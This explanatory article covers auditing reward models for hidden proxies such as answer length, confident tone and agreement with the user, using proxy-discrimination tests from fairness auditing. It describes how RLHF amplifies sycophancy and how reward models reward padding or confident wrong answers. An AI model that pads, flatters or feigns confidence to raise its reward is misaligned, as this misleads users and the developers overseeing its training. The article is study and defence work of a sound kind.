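# Finding hidden proxy variables in reward models with feature decomposition

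## Reward models and how a proxy gets into them

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score for how good the answer is. Developers fit it to comparisons made by people or other AI systems, then use its scores to train a language model or select among its outputs. Reward models are part of a wider technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps: train a language model that can follow instructions, collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. Developers use a learned score because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an open question, but most people can tell which of two answers they like better.

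A reward model may give higher scores for traits that merely accompany good answers, such as length, a confident tone or agreement with the user. The model returns a single number, so this fault is hard to see. One proposed remedy is to split the reward into parts and test each one, using methods that auditors first developed to look for proxy discrimination in credit, policing and hiring models.

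### From preference pairs to a score

The raw material is the preference pair: two answers to one prompt, with a label for the one that the annotator preferred. To get from pairs to scores, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each item i has a hidden strength pᵢ > 0 and that i beats j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). If each strength is an exponential, pᵢ = e^(rᵢ), this becomes

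P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = sigmoid(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r(y) is the score of answer y. Training minimises the loss −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all pairs, to make the observed labels as probable as possible.

Suppose a half-trained model scores two answers at 2.0 and 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and its sigmoid is 0.82, so the model predicts that an annotator will pick the higher-scoring answer 82% of the time. If the annotator did pick it, the loss is 0.20 and training widens the gap a little. If the annotator picked the other one, the loss is 1.70 and training pushes the scores in the opposite direction, about four and a half times as strongly. Scores of 102 and 100.5 would give the same result because the loss depends only on the difference, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with another score for the same prompt.

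The label doesn't include a reason for the choice, so the reward model is trained without any information about which qualities decided it or how much each one mattered. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as causal ambiguity. The model has to infer the reasons from regularities across many pairs, and it can learn a proxy in the process.

### The reward head

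Most reward models are language models with a different last layer. An ordinary language model ends in a layer that gives a value to every token in its vocabulary. The reward model has a reward head in that place, usually a linear one:

r = w·h + b

The activations h are the list of numbers the network has computed at the last token of the answer. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a widely studied open reward model, has 4,096 of them. The weights w form a list of the same length, and w·h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the products. The constant b is the same for every answer, so it cancels in any comparison. Whatever the model has picked up about an answer's correctness, length or tone must therefore be present in h to affect the score, and w determines how much it raises or lowers the score. In *reward-lens*, a software library for looking inside reward models,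 Nadaf (2026) treats w as the natural axis for every question about what a reward model rewards.

### How a small scoring error grows

Developers use the score in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards answers like the high-scoring ones. A KL penalty keeps the language model from moving too far from its starting point. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Best-of-N selection draws N answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the language model.

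Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived what each method does to an attribute that the reward slightly favours. Under idealised reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the trained model's probability of producing an answer is proportional to the original model's probability times e^(βr), where r is the reward and β is the optimisation pressure. The change in how common an attribute is then depends on its covariance with e^(βr) under the original model. The exponential makes small errors matter. Suppose an attribute appears in 20% of answers and adds 0.5 to the score but is otherwise unrelated to it. Its share rises to 29% at β = 1, 65% at β = 4 and 97% at β = 10, with the same scoring error throughout.

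Best-of-N works through ranks instead. It multiplies an answer's probability by N·U^(N−1), where U is the share of answers that score no higher. With N = 16, an answer at the 90th percentile comes out about 3.3 times as often as in a single draw, and an answer at the median about 2,000 times less often. So an attribute spreads if it is over-represented at the very top of the score distribution. A few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can push a language model towards agreement even if agreeing answers score lower on average. But if the original model almost never shows an attribute, there is little to amplify.

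Shapira and colleagues also tested the prediction on sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's false belief. For each prompt containing such a belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As N grew, best-of-N selection made sycophantic answers more frequent on those prompts and rarer on the rest. This is fairly good evidence that whether sycophancy rises or falls depends on which answers the reward model scores higher on average, rather than on optimisation itself.

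*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, so that the experimenters could compare the learned reward model's score, which was being optimised, with the gold score. As optimisation goes on, the gold score first rises and then falls, while the learned score keeps climbing. In that setup, a KL penalty brought no measurable improvement in the gold score reached at a given distance from the starting model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, also studied the effect of the amount of preference data. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence from the original model. The formula closely fitted their experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter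 gold model. When M is the limiting factor, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power.

### Two meanings of "proxy"

Most writing on RLHF uses "proxy" for the whole reward model, which stands in for human judgement. Aouad and colleagues use "proxy reward" in this sense, as Lambert does "proxy objective". Fairness auditors use "proxy" for a single variable within a model, such as a postcode that stands in for race in a lending decision.

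An audit of a reward model looks for proxies in a narrower sense. From here on, a proxy is a part of the reward computation that stands in for an attribute that should not itself earn reward. The formal definition requires measuring both the part's association with the attribute and its influence on the reward. Whether an attribute should earn reward is a judgement that depends on the case. For example, an answer that is longer because it includes a step the user needs deserves its extra points.

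A reward model can be a poor stand-in for human judgement simply because it has seen too few comparisons, the limitation that Aouad and colleagues analyse. More data helps with that, but it does not necessarily stop the model from relying on a proxy variable.

### How training pairs produce a proxy

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 examples from the data behind the Skywork reward models. When only one of two answers used list-style formatting, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For technical jargon the figure was 54.4%. The Bradley–Terry formula converts these percentages into score differences. If a model could detect only whether an answer contained a list, it would minimise its loss by scoring answers with lists log(0.655/0.345) ≈ 0.64 points higher. The same calculation gives about 0.18 points for jargon. A real reward model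 has far more information about each answer, and a good one would reward the content that made the formatted answers better, but nothing in the loss prevents a model from rewarding the list itself.

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, distinguish two ways an irrelevant attribute acquires weight. They split the features of an answer into core features, which determine the preference, and spurious ones, which do not, so the difference in score between two answers also has a core part and a spurious part. A spurious attribute can predict the winner directly, because winners have more of it on average. It can also vary together with a core feature and gain some of that feature's predictive power, which they call leakage. Both effects depend only on the distribution that the pairs come from, so collecting more pairs from the same distribution does not prevent either.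 Their analysis concerns direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on pairs without a separate reward model, but its loss has the same Bradley–Terry form, so the argument should carry over to a linear reward head.

A reward model that can measure quality may still give weight to other attributes, mostly because it measures quality poorly. Length is easy to read off an answer and correctness is not, so the model uses length to predict what its estimate of correctness misses. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates this with a hidden variable, user engagement, that raises both the quality of the content and the length of the response. Length has no causal effect on preference in the simulation, but a regression on estimated quality and length still gave length a weight of about 0.53. Padding a response would therefore raise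 its score by about 0.53 points per unit of length without improving the content. This is a toy simulation with a simple regression in place of a neural network, and the particular number means little outside it.

Sometimes annotators really do favour the attribute. Shapira and colleagues show that a reward for agreement can only come from pairs in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. Whether the reward favours agreement depends on the average log-odds with which annotators choose it in those pairs, not on how often they choose it overall. Suppose annotators choose agreement 60% of the time in nine such pairs and 1% of the time in a tenth. Agreement gets 54% of the votes, but the average log-odds is slightly negative (−0.09), so a reward fitted to these choices will favour correction. When the average is positive, the model can learn to reward agreement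 even from data covering both sides of an issue, because annotators favour the user's view, whichever side that is. They may do so because they find agreement more supportive or because they share the user's mistake. Given the second possibility, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the problem is worse where the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers.

Training can also exaggerate what is in the data. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested pairs of answers rewritten to differ mainly in one attribute. The attributes they studied had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with human choices. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (2026), written for OpenAI, Sodhi, Li and colleagues acknowledge that reward models can absorb sycophancy and superficial stylistic preferences from noisy labels, and that developers often do not know in depth what a reward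 model rewards.

### Splitting the score

A final score can hide a proxy such as length because very different sums can have the same total. Suppose two answers both score 3.0, but one gets 2.6 points for being correct and 0.4 for its length, while the other gets 1.0 for being correct and 2.0 for its length. A developer who sees only the totals has no reason to worry about either answer. Accuracy on held-out pairs may not reveal the fault either, because test pairs from the same collection contain the same correlation, so a model that rewards length will still predict which answer was preferred.

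Since the reward head is linear, splitting the activations into a sum also splits the reward into a sum. If h = h₁ + h₂ + …, then r = w·h₁ + w·h₂ + … + b, and each term is that part's contribution to the score. Nadaf applies this to the network's own layers. In a transformer, every layer adds to a running total that reaches the head, so the reward of a 32-layer model is exactly the sum of 65 contributions plus b. This sum describes only the last step. The layers before the head are not linear, and when one contribution is removed, others may make up for it. A part's share of the score can therefore differ from the effect of removing that part, as it did in the two reward models that Nadaf tested. Layers are also awkward units for an audit, since a single layer's contribution could reflect both length and correctness. Other decompositions use named objectives or learned directions in the activations.

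A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a way of learning the parts from the activations themselves. It is a small network with two halves. The encoder takes an activation vector x and produces a much longer list z of feature values, nearly all of them zero. The decoder tries to rebuild x from z. In the version that Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, use, the equations are

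z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre)) and x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre.

W_enc and W_dec are learned matrices and b_pre is a learned offset. TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖². Because only K features can be active for any one input, the network does best when each feature captures something that recurs across many inputs. The hope is that these are concepts a person would recognise. Zhang and colleagues made the list of features 16 times as long as the activation vector, so a vector of 4,096 numbers has 65,536 features, of which 192 may be active at once.

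Each feature i has a direction dᵢ in activation space, one column of W_dec. Replacing h with its reconstruction gives r ≈ Σ zᵢ(w·dᵢ) plus a constant, so w·dᵢ is the weight of feature i in the reward. The sum is approximate because the reconstruction is. Zhang and colleagues avoid the approximation by building the encoder into the reward model and training a new head directly on the features. A language model usually names each feature after reading passages in which the feature is active, so the name is a hypothesis about the feature.

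Splitting the reward would make length easier to detect as a proxy in the example of the two answers that both score 3.0, if the split separated length from correctness. But a decomposition may spread length over dozens of features or mix it with thoroughness, and some of the 65,536 features will track length by accident. An easier test is to lengthen an answer without adding content and compare the scores of the two versions.

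## Defining proxy use: the test taken from discrimination auditing

Comparing a padded answer with the original shows whether length affects the score overall, but deciding whether some part inside the model is a proxy for length requires a definition of a proxy. Researchers who study lending and hiring models faced the same problem, because a bank can delete race from its data and still end up with a model that reconstructs race from addresses. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) defines proxy use of a protected attribute Z as an intermediate computation that is strongly associated with Z and causally influences the output. Both conditions are required, so a computation that tracks race without affecting the decision does not count.

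### Four ways to decide on a loan

Datta and colleagues explain the definition with four imaginary lending models. Applicants live in four zip codes, two predominantly white (w₁ and w₂) and two predominantly black (b₁ and b₂). The bank may also know an applicant's level of interest in a loan (high or low), which is unrelated to race.

- **Explicit use.** The bank uses race itself to decide who gets a loan. An outsider can discover this by changing the race on an application and seeing the decision change.
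- **Inferred use.** The bank has no record of race but lends only to people in w₁ and w₂. Comparing approval rates by race reveals the pattern.
- **No use.** The bank lends in w₁ and b₁, which might both be suburbs. Zip code could reveal race, but this grouping of zip codes has nothing to do with race.
- **Masked use.** The bank favours w₁ and w₂, and hides this by also offering loans to people with little interest, who will probably turn them down.

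Taken literally, the masked rule would still approve more white applicants. The rates would match exactly if half of each group had high interest and the bank approved high-interest applicants from the white areas and low-interest applicants from the black areas. It would then approve half of each group, as the no-use bank does, so comparing approval rates could not distinguish the two banks. Their internal computations would still differ, because only the masked model checks whether the applicant lives in w₁ or w₂, which amounts to checking race.

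Equal group averages can hide a proxy even when no one intends it. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) describes a hypothetical racially biased policing model that someone "repairs" by lowering the risk scores of arbitrary members of the disadvantaged group until the group averages match. The biased model still determines the scores of everyone else in that group.

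Datta and colleagues found a mild version of this in real data from *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a US lawsuit over promotion exams for 118 firefighters. The promotion rule had one branch for lieutenants and one for captains. They measured association with minority status on a scale from 0 to 1. The whole rule scored 0.044, while the two branches scored 0.051 and 0.060. The differences and the sample are both small, so the case is more useful as an illustration than as evidence.

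### Measuring association and influence

Real proxies are rarely perfect, so the definition needs numbers. Datta and colleagues measure the association between a part's value X and the attribute Z by normalised mutual information:

d(X, Z) = 1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X, Z)

The conditional entropy H(X|Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Z is known, and H(X, Z) is the uncertainty about the two together. The result is 0 if X and Z are independent and 1 if each determines the other. Relabelling the values doesn't change the result, so a part that outputs 0 for white applicants and 1 for black applicants gets the same result as one that does the reverse.

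To measure influence, write the model as a part p₁ and a remainder p₂ that takes the part's value as an input. Draw two applicants x and x′ at random, compute the part for x′, and put that value into the calculation for x. Influence is the probability that the decision changes:

ι = P[ p₂(x, p₁(x)) ≠ p₂(x, p₁(x′)) ]

Everything else about x stays fixed, so any change in the decision comes from the part. A model has (ε, δ)-proxy use of Z if at least one part has an association of ε or more and an influence of δ or more. The auditor chooses both thresholds.

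The table applies these formulas to simple versions of the four loan models. It assumes equal numbers of black and white applicants, four equally common zip codes that each have residents of only one race, and high interest among half of each group.

| Model | Part | Association of part with race | Influence of part | Association of decision with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit use | race | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
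| Inferred use | lives in w₁ or w₂ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| No use | lives in w₁ or b₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Masked use | lives in w₁ or w₂ | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Influence is 0.5 throughout because a randomly drawn applicant has the opposite value half the time, and in these models the opposite value always changes the decision.

### Why association must run in both directions

The formula includes both H(X|Z) and H(Z|X), so a high score requires the part to predict the attribute and the attribute to predict the part. If the measure required only the first, the no-use bank would count as using a proxy just for looking at zip codes, because zip code predicts race perfectly in the example. A one-way rule would also find proxy use in most machine-learned models because, as Datta and colleagues point out, almost any protected attribute can be predicted from the inputs taken together, given enough input features.

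The two-way measure lowers the score of the full zip code from 1 to 0.5, because knowing someone's race still leaves two possible zip codes. With 1,024 equally common zip codes, the score would be 0.1. An auditor who set ε at 0.5 or below in the four-area example would still flag the no-use bank, because the zip code is an influential part of its model. Likewise, even if a reward model's full list of 4,096 activations predicts an answer's length, the list also contains much that length does not predict, so it is not a length proxy as a whole.

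This protection has a drawback for sparse features. Suppose half of all answers flatter the user, and a feature is active on 5% of answers, all of them flattering. Its association with flattery is only about 0.04, because it is inactive on nine in ten flattering answers. An audit that tested features one at a time could overlook a dozen such features.

Not all later definitions keep the two-way requirement. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) defines an explanation of a single decision as a factor of proxy discrimination if it does not mention the protected attribute but applies only to people who share the same value of it. An explanation that applies only to men would qualify, even if it applied to very few of them. Under a definition like this, the narrow flattery feature would clearly be a proxy.

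### Searching the parts of a program

The detection algorithm of Datta and colleagues checks every sub-expression of a model written as a program and reports those that pass both thresholds. In a decision tree, the sub-expressions include the conditions and subtrees. In a sum, they include any subset of the terms, so the algorithm can find a proxy split between the first and third terms. Datta and colleagues prove that the search is sound (everything it reports is proxy use under their definition) and complete (it finds every such proxy among the sub-expressions it checks).

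Comparing all pairs of applicants would be slow, so the algorithm samples them. By a standard bound, about 740 random pairs are enough to estimate influence to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Chance associations are a more serious problem because a large model has many parts to test. The group's companion paper, *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), recommends repeating the search on separate portions of the data and tightening the significance threshold to account for the number of tests.

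The algorithm handled decision trees, random forests and linear models. Datta and colleagues note that a deep network could be written in the same programming language, but the program would be too large to be practical. They also acknowledge that their implementation misses proxies made of many expressions that each have a weak influence. Yeom and colleagues later adapted the definition to linear models, where a part can be any weighted combination of terms.

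### Why the verdict depends on the decomposition

It would be simpler to define proxy use by a model's behaviour, without reference to how anyone writes the model down. Datta and colleagues prove that no such definition can have all four of these properties:

- **Explicit use:** if Z is an input and affects the output, the model has proxy use of Z.
- **Preprocessing:** replacing an input with a function that predicts it perfectly from the other inputs does not remove proxy use.
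- **Dummy:** adding or removing an input that has no effect on the output makes no difference.
- **Independence:** a model whose inputs are all independent of Z has no proxy use of Z.

The proof, in the companion paper, uses three binary variables. Let X and Z be independent fair coin flips, and let Y = X ⊕ Z, where ⊕ (exclusive or) gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Take a model that outputs Y ⊕ Z. It has proxy use of Z by the explicit use property. Adding X as an idle input doesn't change this, by the dummy property. Since Y always equals X ⊕ Z, the preprocessing property lets us substitute X ⊕ Z for Y, and the resulting model, X ⊕ Z ⊕ Z, still has proxy use of Z. But the two Zs cancel, so the model outputs X, and we can drop Z as an idle input. These steps imply that a model of X alone has proxy use of Z, which contradicts the independence property.

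Datta and colleagues avoid the contradiction by judging the program as written. The program X ⊕ Z ⊕ Z contains a step that uses Z, while the program X does not, so they get different verdicts even though their outputs are always the same. Every finding of proxy use therefore depends on how the program is decomposed.

Suppose one layer of a reward model adds 0.3 points for every hundred extra words and a later layer subtracts the same amount. A decomposition by layers will show two length proxies, while one that adds the two layers together will show none. Padding does not affect the final score, so a developer might reasonably call the first result a false alarm, unless the cancellation fails on unusual answers. Finding no proxy rules out proxies only in the parts that were searched. An SAE makes this limitation worse, because the completeness proof then covers only the SAE's features, not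 the reconstruction error.

### Other ways to audit for discrimination

Three other approaches avoid decomposing the model. In *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016) remove all information about an attribute from the data and measure how much the model's accuracy falls. Because other columns can also reveal the attribute, they delete its column and shift the values in every other column until each group has the same distribution. The auditor doesn't have to retrain the model and needs only its outputs.

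Their synthetic test shows how obscuring a feature differs from randomising it. They gave each item a number i and three features, A = i, B = 2i and C = −i. A decision tree trained on the data used only A, so randomising B had no effect on it. But obscuring all information about B cut accuracy from 100% to 53%, because A contains the same information.

This test would also catch the masked bank, because half of its decisions would change once zip code carried no information about race. But if the procedure reassigned the affected applicants to zip codes at random, a quarter of the no-use bank's decisions would change too, even though race plays no part in them. The method measures each attribute's total influence without locating the computation responsible. Adler and colleagues also warn that it may not remove all the information about an attribute, because it adjusts one column at a time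 and a combination of columns can still reveal the attribute.

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla et al., 2017) starts from a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which. Its main example is admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted a lower share of women than of men overall because women applied to more competitive departments. After accounting for department, the admission rate was slightly higher for women. If we accept department choice as a legitimate reason for the overall difference, it is a "resolving variable", and gender's influence on admission through that choice is not discrimination. The paper proves that no criterion based only on the joint distribution of the data can generally determine whether unresolved discrimination remains, since two different causal graphs can produce the same data.

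Under a causal definition, a predictor shows no proxy discrimination if intervening to set the proxy P to any value leaves the distribution of predictions unchanged. This can conflict with the definition of Datta and colleagues. Suppose a prediction is R = λ_P·P + λ_X·X, and each unit of P raises X by β. The total effect of P on R is λ_P + λ_X·β. With λ_X = 2, β = 0.5 and λ_P = −1, the total is zero, so there is no proxy discrimination in the causal sense. But P still has a weight of −1 when X is held fixed, so the decomposition test will count it as influential.

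The total effect is closer to what matters during language-model training. If padding an answer also makes it seem more thorough, a language model gains from both effects. But calculating the total effect requires a causal graph whose assumptions the auditor has to defend, while the method used by Datta and colleagues doesn't require a graph.

*FairTest*, a tool by Tramèr, Atlidakis and colleagues (2015), looks for subgroups in which outcomes differ by a trait such as income. It repeatedly splits the population on whichever other attribute produces the strongest association between that trait and the outcome in the resulting groups, then checks the findings on separate data. In a simulation of an online shop that gave discounts to people living near a competitor's stores, 6% of lower-income customers and 6% of higher-income customers paid the higher price. Among white Californians, 8% of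 lower-income customers and 4% of higher-income customers paid it.

A search like this could split the masked bank's applicants by their interest in a loan. Among applicants with high interest, all those from white areas get loans and none from black areas do. So an auditor can detect the masked bank from outside if they have recorded the right variable and consider splitting on it. An auditor who inspects the model's parts doesn't have to guess the mask, but needs access to the model and a decomposition in which the proxy appears as a part.

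### Capacity and use

Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, compared existing definitions and separated two elements that people often confuse. Proxy capacity is how accurately a variable can recreate the protected attribute. Proxy use means that the variable helps produce the output. Because capacity is so common and can be measured in so many ways, Tschantz warns of auditors going "proxy fishing". A list of SAE features that correlate with length is evidence only of capacity.

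In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) apply the distinction to European Union law. They argue that an algorithm discriminates directly if it relies on a criterion "inextricably linked" to a protected characteristic (capacity) and that criterion significantly influences someone's less favourable treatment (use). If a claimant shows both, the organisation generally cannot justify the treatment. Relying on a weaker proxy is indirect discrimination, which an organisation can defend as a proportionate way to reach a legitimate aim.

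A British case illustrates the strict end. A swimming pool gave free entry to people over the state retirement age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. The rule disadvantaged only men, and the court treated it as direct discrimination even though it didn't affect most men. British courts ask whether everyone disadvantaged has the characteristic, but don't require everyone with the characteristic to be disadvantaged. This test is one-way, unlike the measure used by Datta and colleagues.

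Weerts and colleagues use census data to show that an overall score can understate capacity. The mutual information between sex and a person's relationship to the head of the household was 0.271, on a scale where 1 would mean the two were interchangeable. Of the 19,716 people listed as "husband", all but one were male. Other categories, such as "not in family", were more mixed and lowered the score. An auditor who sees a middling score for a component should therefore check its individual values before dismissing it.

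### From lending to reward models

The definition transfers to reward models with few changes:

| Discrimination audit | Reward-model audit |
|---|---|
| Protected attribute, such as race | Unwanted attribute, such as length or agreement with the user |
| Population of applicants | Collection of prompts and answers |
| Intermediate computation | Component of the reward |
| Loan decision | Score, or which of two answers scores higher |
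| Business necessity | Exempt use |
| Normative oracle | The auditor's judgement |

Influence has to be measured somewhat differently for a reward model, because a reward is a continuous number that shifts slightly after almost any swap, whereas a loan decision either changes or does not. An auditor can measure the average squared change, as Yeom and colleagues do for regression, or count how often a swap reverses the order of a preference pair.

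Datta and colleagues' algorithm finds the part of a model that uses a proxy, and a person, whom they call the normative oracle, decides whether that use is acceptable. The companion paper describes two cases that could not have been decided from the measurements alone. One model predicted which secondary-school students would fail a class, and its check for low study time was a proxy for alcohol use. The authors considered this appropriate because study time is plainly relevant to grades. Another model chose whom to show contraception advertisements, and its check on education was a proxy for religion. They thought this might be a real concern.

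Auditing reward models requires the same kind of judgement. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests reward models for sycophancy but leaves out questions that a model gets wrong without a hint from the user, because following the user's suggestion may then be reasonable. This in effect treats agreement with the user as exempt on those questions.

A few papers already study sycophancy and discrimination together. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) tests one causal training method on sycophancy, length bias and discrimination. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) treats sycophancy and gender discrimination as cases of the same problem, bias in the preference labels. It builds rewards from a rubric, a list of named criteria, and argues that this gives the reward model less capacity to learn a bias that depends on information outside the rubric. Like deleting race from a bank's data, this can leave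 the bias in place if the remaining criteria can be used to reconstruct the missing information.

### Where the analogy fails

Unlike a loan applicant, who cannot change race to suit the bank's model, a language model can change the length of its answers, and training rewards it for doing so. Association and influence both depend on the population the examples come from, and training changes that population. Suppose a component adds 2 points to the 1% of answers with some unusual feature. A random swap changes the component's value only about 2% of the time, so its influence will fall below most thresholds. But under the idealised formula for reinforcement learning given earlier, optimisation at β = 4 would raise the share of these answers from 1% to 97%. An auditor of reward models should therefore measure the size of the effect as well as its frequency, and repeat the audit on answers from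 the trained model.

An auditor can also change length more easily than race or gender. Kilbertus and colleagues note that interventions on race or gender are hard even to conceive of, so they intervene on proxies such as names. Anyone can lengthen an answer, although keeping everything else the same is harder.

The causal order may also be reversed. At Berkeley, gender influenced the choice of department, which influenced admission. In a good long answer, the legitimate reason for a high reward is the needed information, which also makes the answer longer. An overall correlation between length and reward therefore cannot separate the effect of the information from the effect of length.

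Finally, no law lists the attributes that a reward model must ignore. Discrimination law names characteristics such as race and sex, and a US rule of thumb for hiring generally treats a selection rate for one group below four-fifths of another's as a sign of discrimination. Reward models have no equivalent rule for setting ε or δ, and the list of attributes to check is still growing. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects reports of reward models influenced by attributes such as overconfidence, answer position, redundant whitespace and invented supporting details. Auditors have to choose their own attributes, exemptions and thresholds, so two careful teams could reach different verdicts on the same model. Stating those choices before looking at the results at least prevents a team from adjusting them to excuse what it finds.

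## Setting the baseline: what tests of the whole reward model find

Before decomposing a reward model, an auditor should find out how much they can learn from its scores alone. A whole-model test uses only prompts, answers and the final scores the model gives them, so outsiders can run one without access to the model's weights. Its results are the baseline that a decomposition has to improve on. Such tests have already revealed large errors in how recent reward models treat length, confidence and agreement with the user.

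Each of these attributes sometimes deserves its reward, so the auditor first has to separate exempt use from faulty use:

| Attribute | Exempt use | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The extra words carry information the user needs | Padding changes whether a correct answer beats an incorrect one |
| Confidence | The answer is right and sounds sure | A confident wrong answer beats a hedged right one |
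| Agreement | The user is right | The user is wrong and the agreeing answer still scores higher |

Applying the table requires knowing what is true or what the user needs, so most of the experiments below use questions with known answers, such as school mathematics. Their results may not carry over to open-ended advice or writing.

### Length

The simplest measure of length bias is the correlation between an answer's length and its score. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained reward models on three sets of preference pairs: long answers to general questions (WebGPT), technical answers ranked by upvotes (Stack) and synthetic conversations (RLCD). Across eight answers to the same prompt, the average correlation between length and score was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. These correlations were strong even though the longer answer had won in only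 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of the preference pairs, respectively.

They also measured how much of the reward gain during reinforcement learning came from longer answers. They sorted answers from before and after training into 20-token length bins and compared average rewards within each bin. Higher rewards for answers of similar length accounted for 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where answers were already close to the length limit.

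Training on a reward based only on closeness to a target length worked about as well as training on the learned reward. Language models acting as annotators preferred the length-trained model's answers to the starting model's 56% of the time on WebGPT and 64% on RLCD, compared with 58% and 63% for the learned reward. These annotators may favour length, but that cannot fully explain the result, because choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced even longer text and won only 48% and 52% of the time.

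Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding length may be legitimate, because a longer answer can be more informative. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) therefore splits the preference for long answers into desirability (roughly, how good the answer is apart from its length) and information mass (roughly, how much it tells the reader). Its experiments use answers that language models were prompted to write in several styles, including one full of trivial details and one that goes deeper into the question.

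*Judging the Judges* (2026) separates length from quality with matched pairs. Some pairs compare an answer with a copy padded with filler, and others compare a complete answer with a truncated one. A judge that responds only to length will prefer the longer answer in both kinds of pair, while one that responds to quality will prefer it only when the shorter answer is incomplete. The study tested five language-model judges, not reward models, but the design would work for either. Three judges favoured filler, with bias scores from +0.24 to +0.44, but still picked the complete answer over the truncated one 88–100% of the time. A Claude model slightly disfavoured filler (−0.12) and picked the complete answer 96% of the time.

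*One Bias After Another* reports the most thorough measurements on reward models. It tested five: three second-generation Skywork models, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older OpenAssistant model based on the language model DeBERTa. For each problem in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, the researchers had a small Llama model attempt a solution 100 times and picked one correct and one incorrect attempt. The same model then rewrote the correct solution at two to three times the length or more, keeping the same answer. This gave each problem a concise correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer (184 words) and a verbose correct answer (477 words).

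If length makes no difference, the two correct versions should beat the incorrect answer equally often. A reward model can meet this standard and still prefer one correct version to the other. The table shows how often each version won. The last column gives the correlation between length and score on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark for reward models.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer wins | Verbose correct answer wins | Change in points | Length–score correlation on RewardBench 2 |
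|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 | 0.61 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 | 0.27 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 | 0.47 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 | 0.30 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 | 0.37 |

DeBERTa did no better than chance when the correct and incorrect solutions were similar in length. Making the correct solutions much longer raised its accuracy to 83.7%. Padding the incorrect solutions instead would probably have pushed its accuracy below chance, because of the same preference for longer solutions.

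The four newer models had the opposite fault. Padding a correct solution made it more likely to lose to a wrong one, and AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy fell to little better than chance. The models' developers had curated the training data to remove the usual preference for long answers, and the researchers conclude that such efforts can overcorrect. Length may not explain the whole drop, though. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote the long versions, and any mistakes it introduced would also have lowered their scores.

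The correlations in the last column are all positive, even for the four models that penalised padding. A developer who saw only the correlation for AllenAI-Llama-8B might add a length penalty and make the model penalise long correct solutions even more. Both measurements can be right, because the longer answers in RewardBench 2 may be better, or the model may treat length differently in maths than in conversation. But the matched test is better evidence of whether length itself affects the score, because only that test holds correctness fixed.

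### Confidence

A confident tone is helpful in a correct answer and harmful in a wrong one. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models make this distinction. They took pairs of answers, one labelled chosen and the other rejected, from RewardBench, an earlier version of the same benchmark. They added a line to each answer stating a confidence score, drawn at random from 7–10 for high confidence or 0–3 for low. The prompt explained the scale.

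The tests covered a standard reward model and a language model trained by direct preference optimisation, which implicitly defines a reward. When two copies of a chosen answer differed only in the confidence line, the models preferred the copy with the high confidence score, as they should. But they also preferred the high score when both copies were of a rejected answer. When the chosen answer had low confidence and the rejected one had high confidence, the models picked the rejected answer much more often than in the original pairs.

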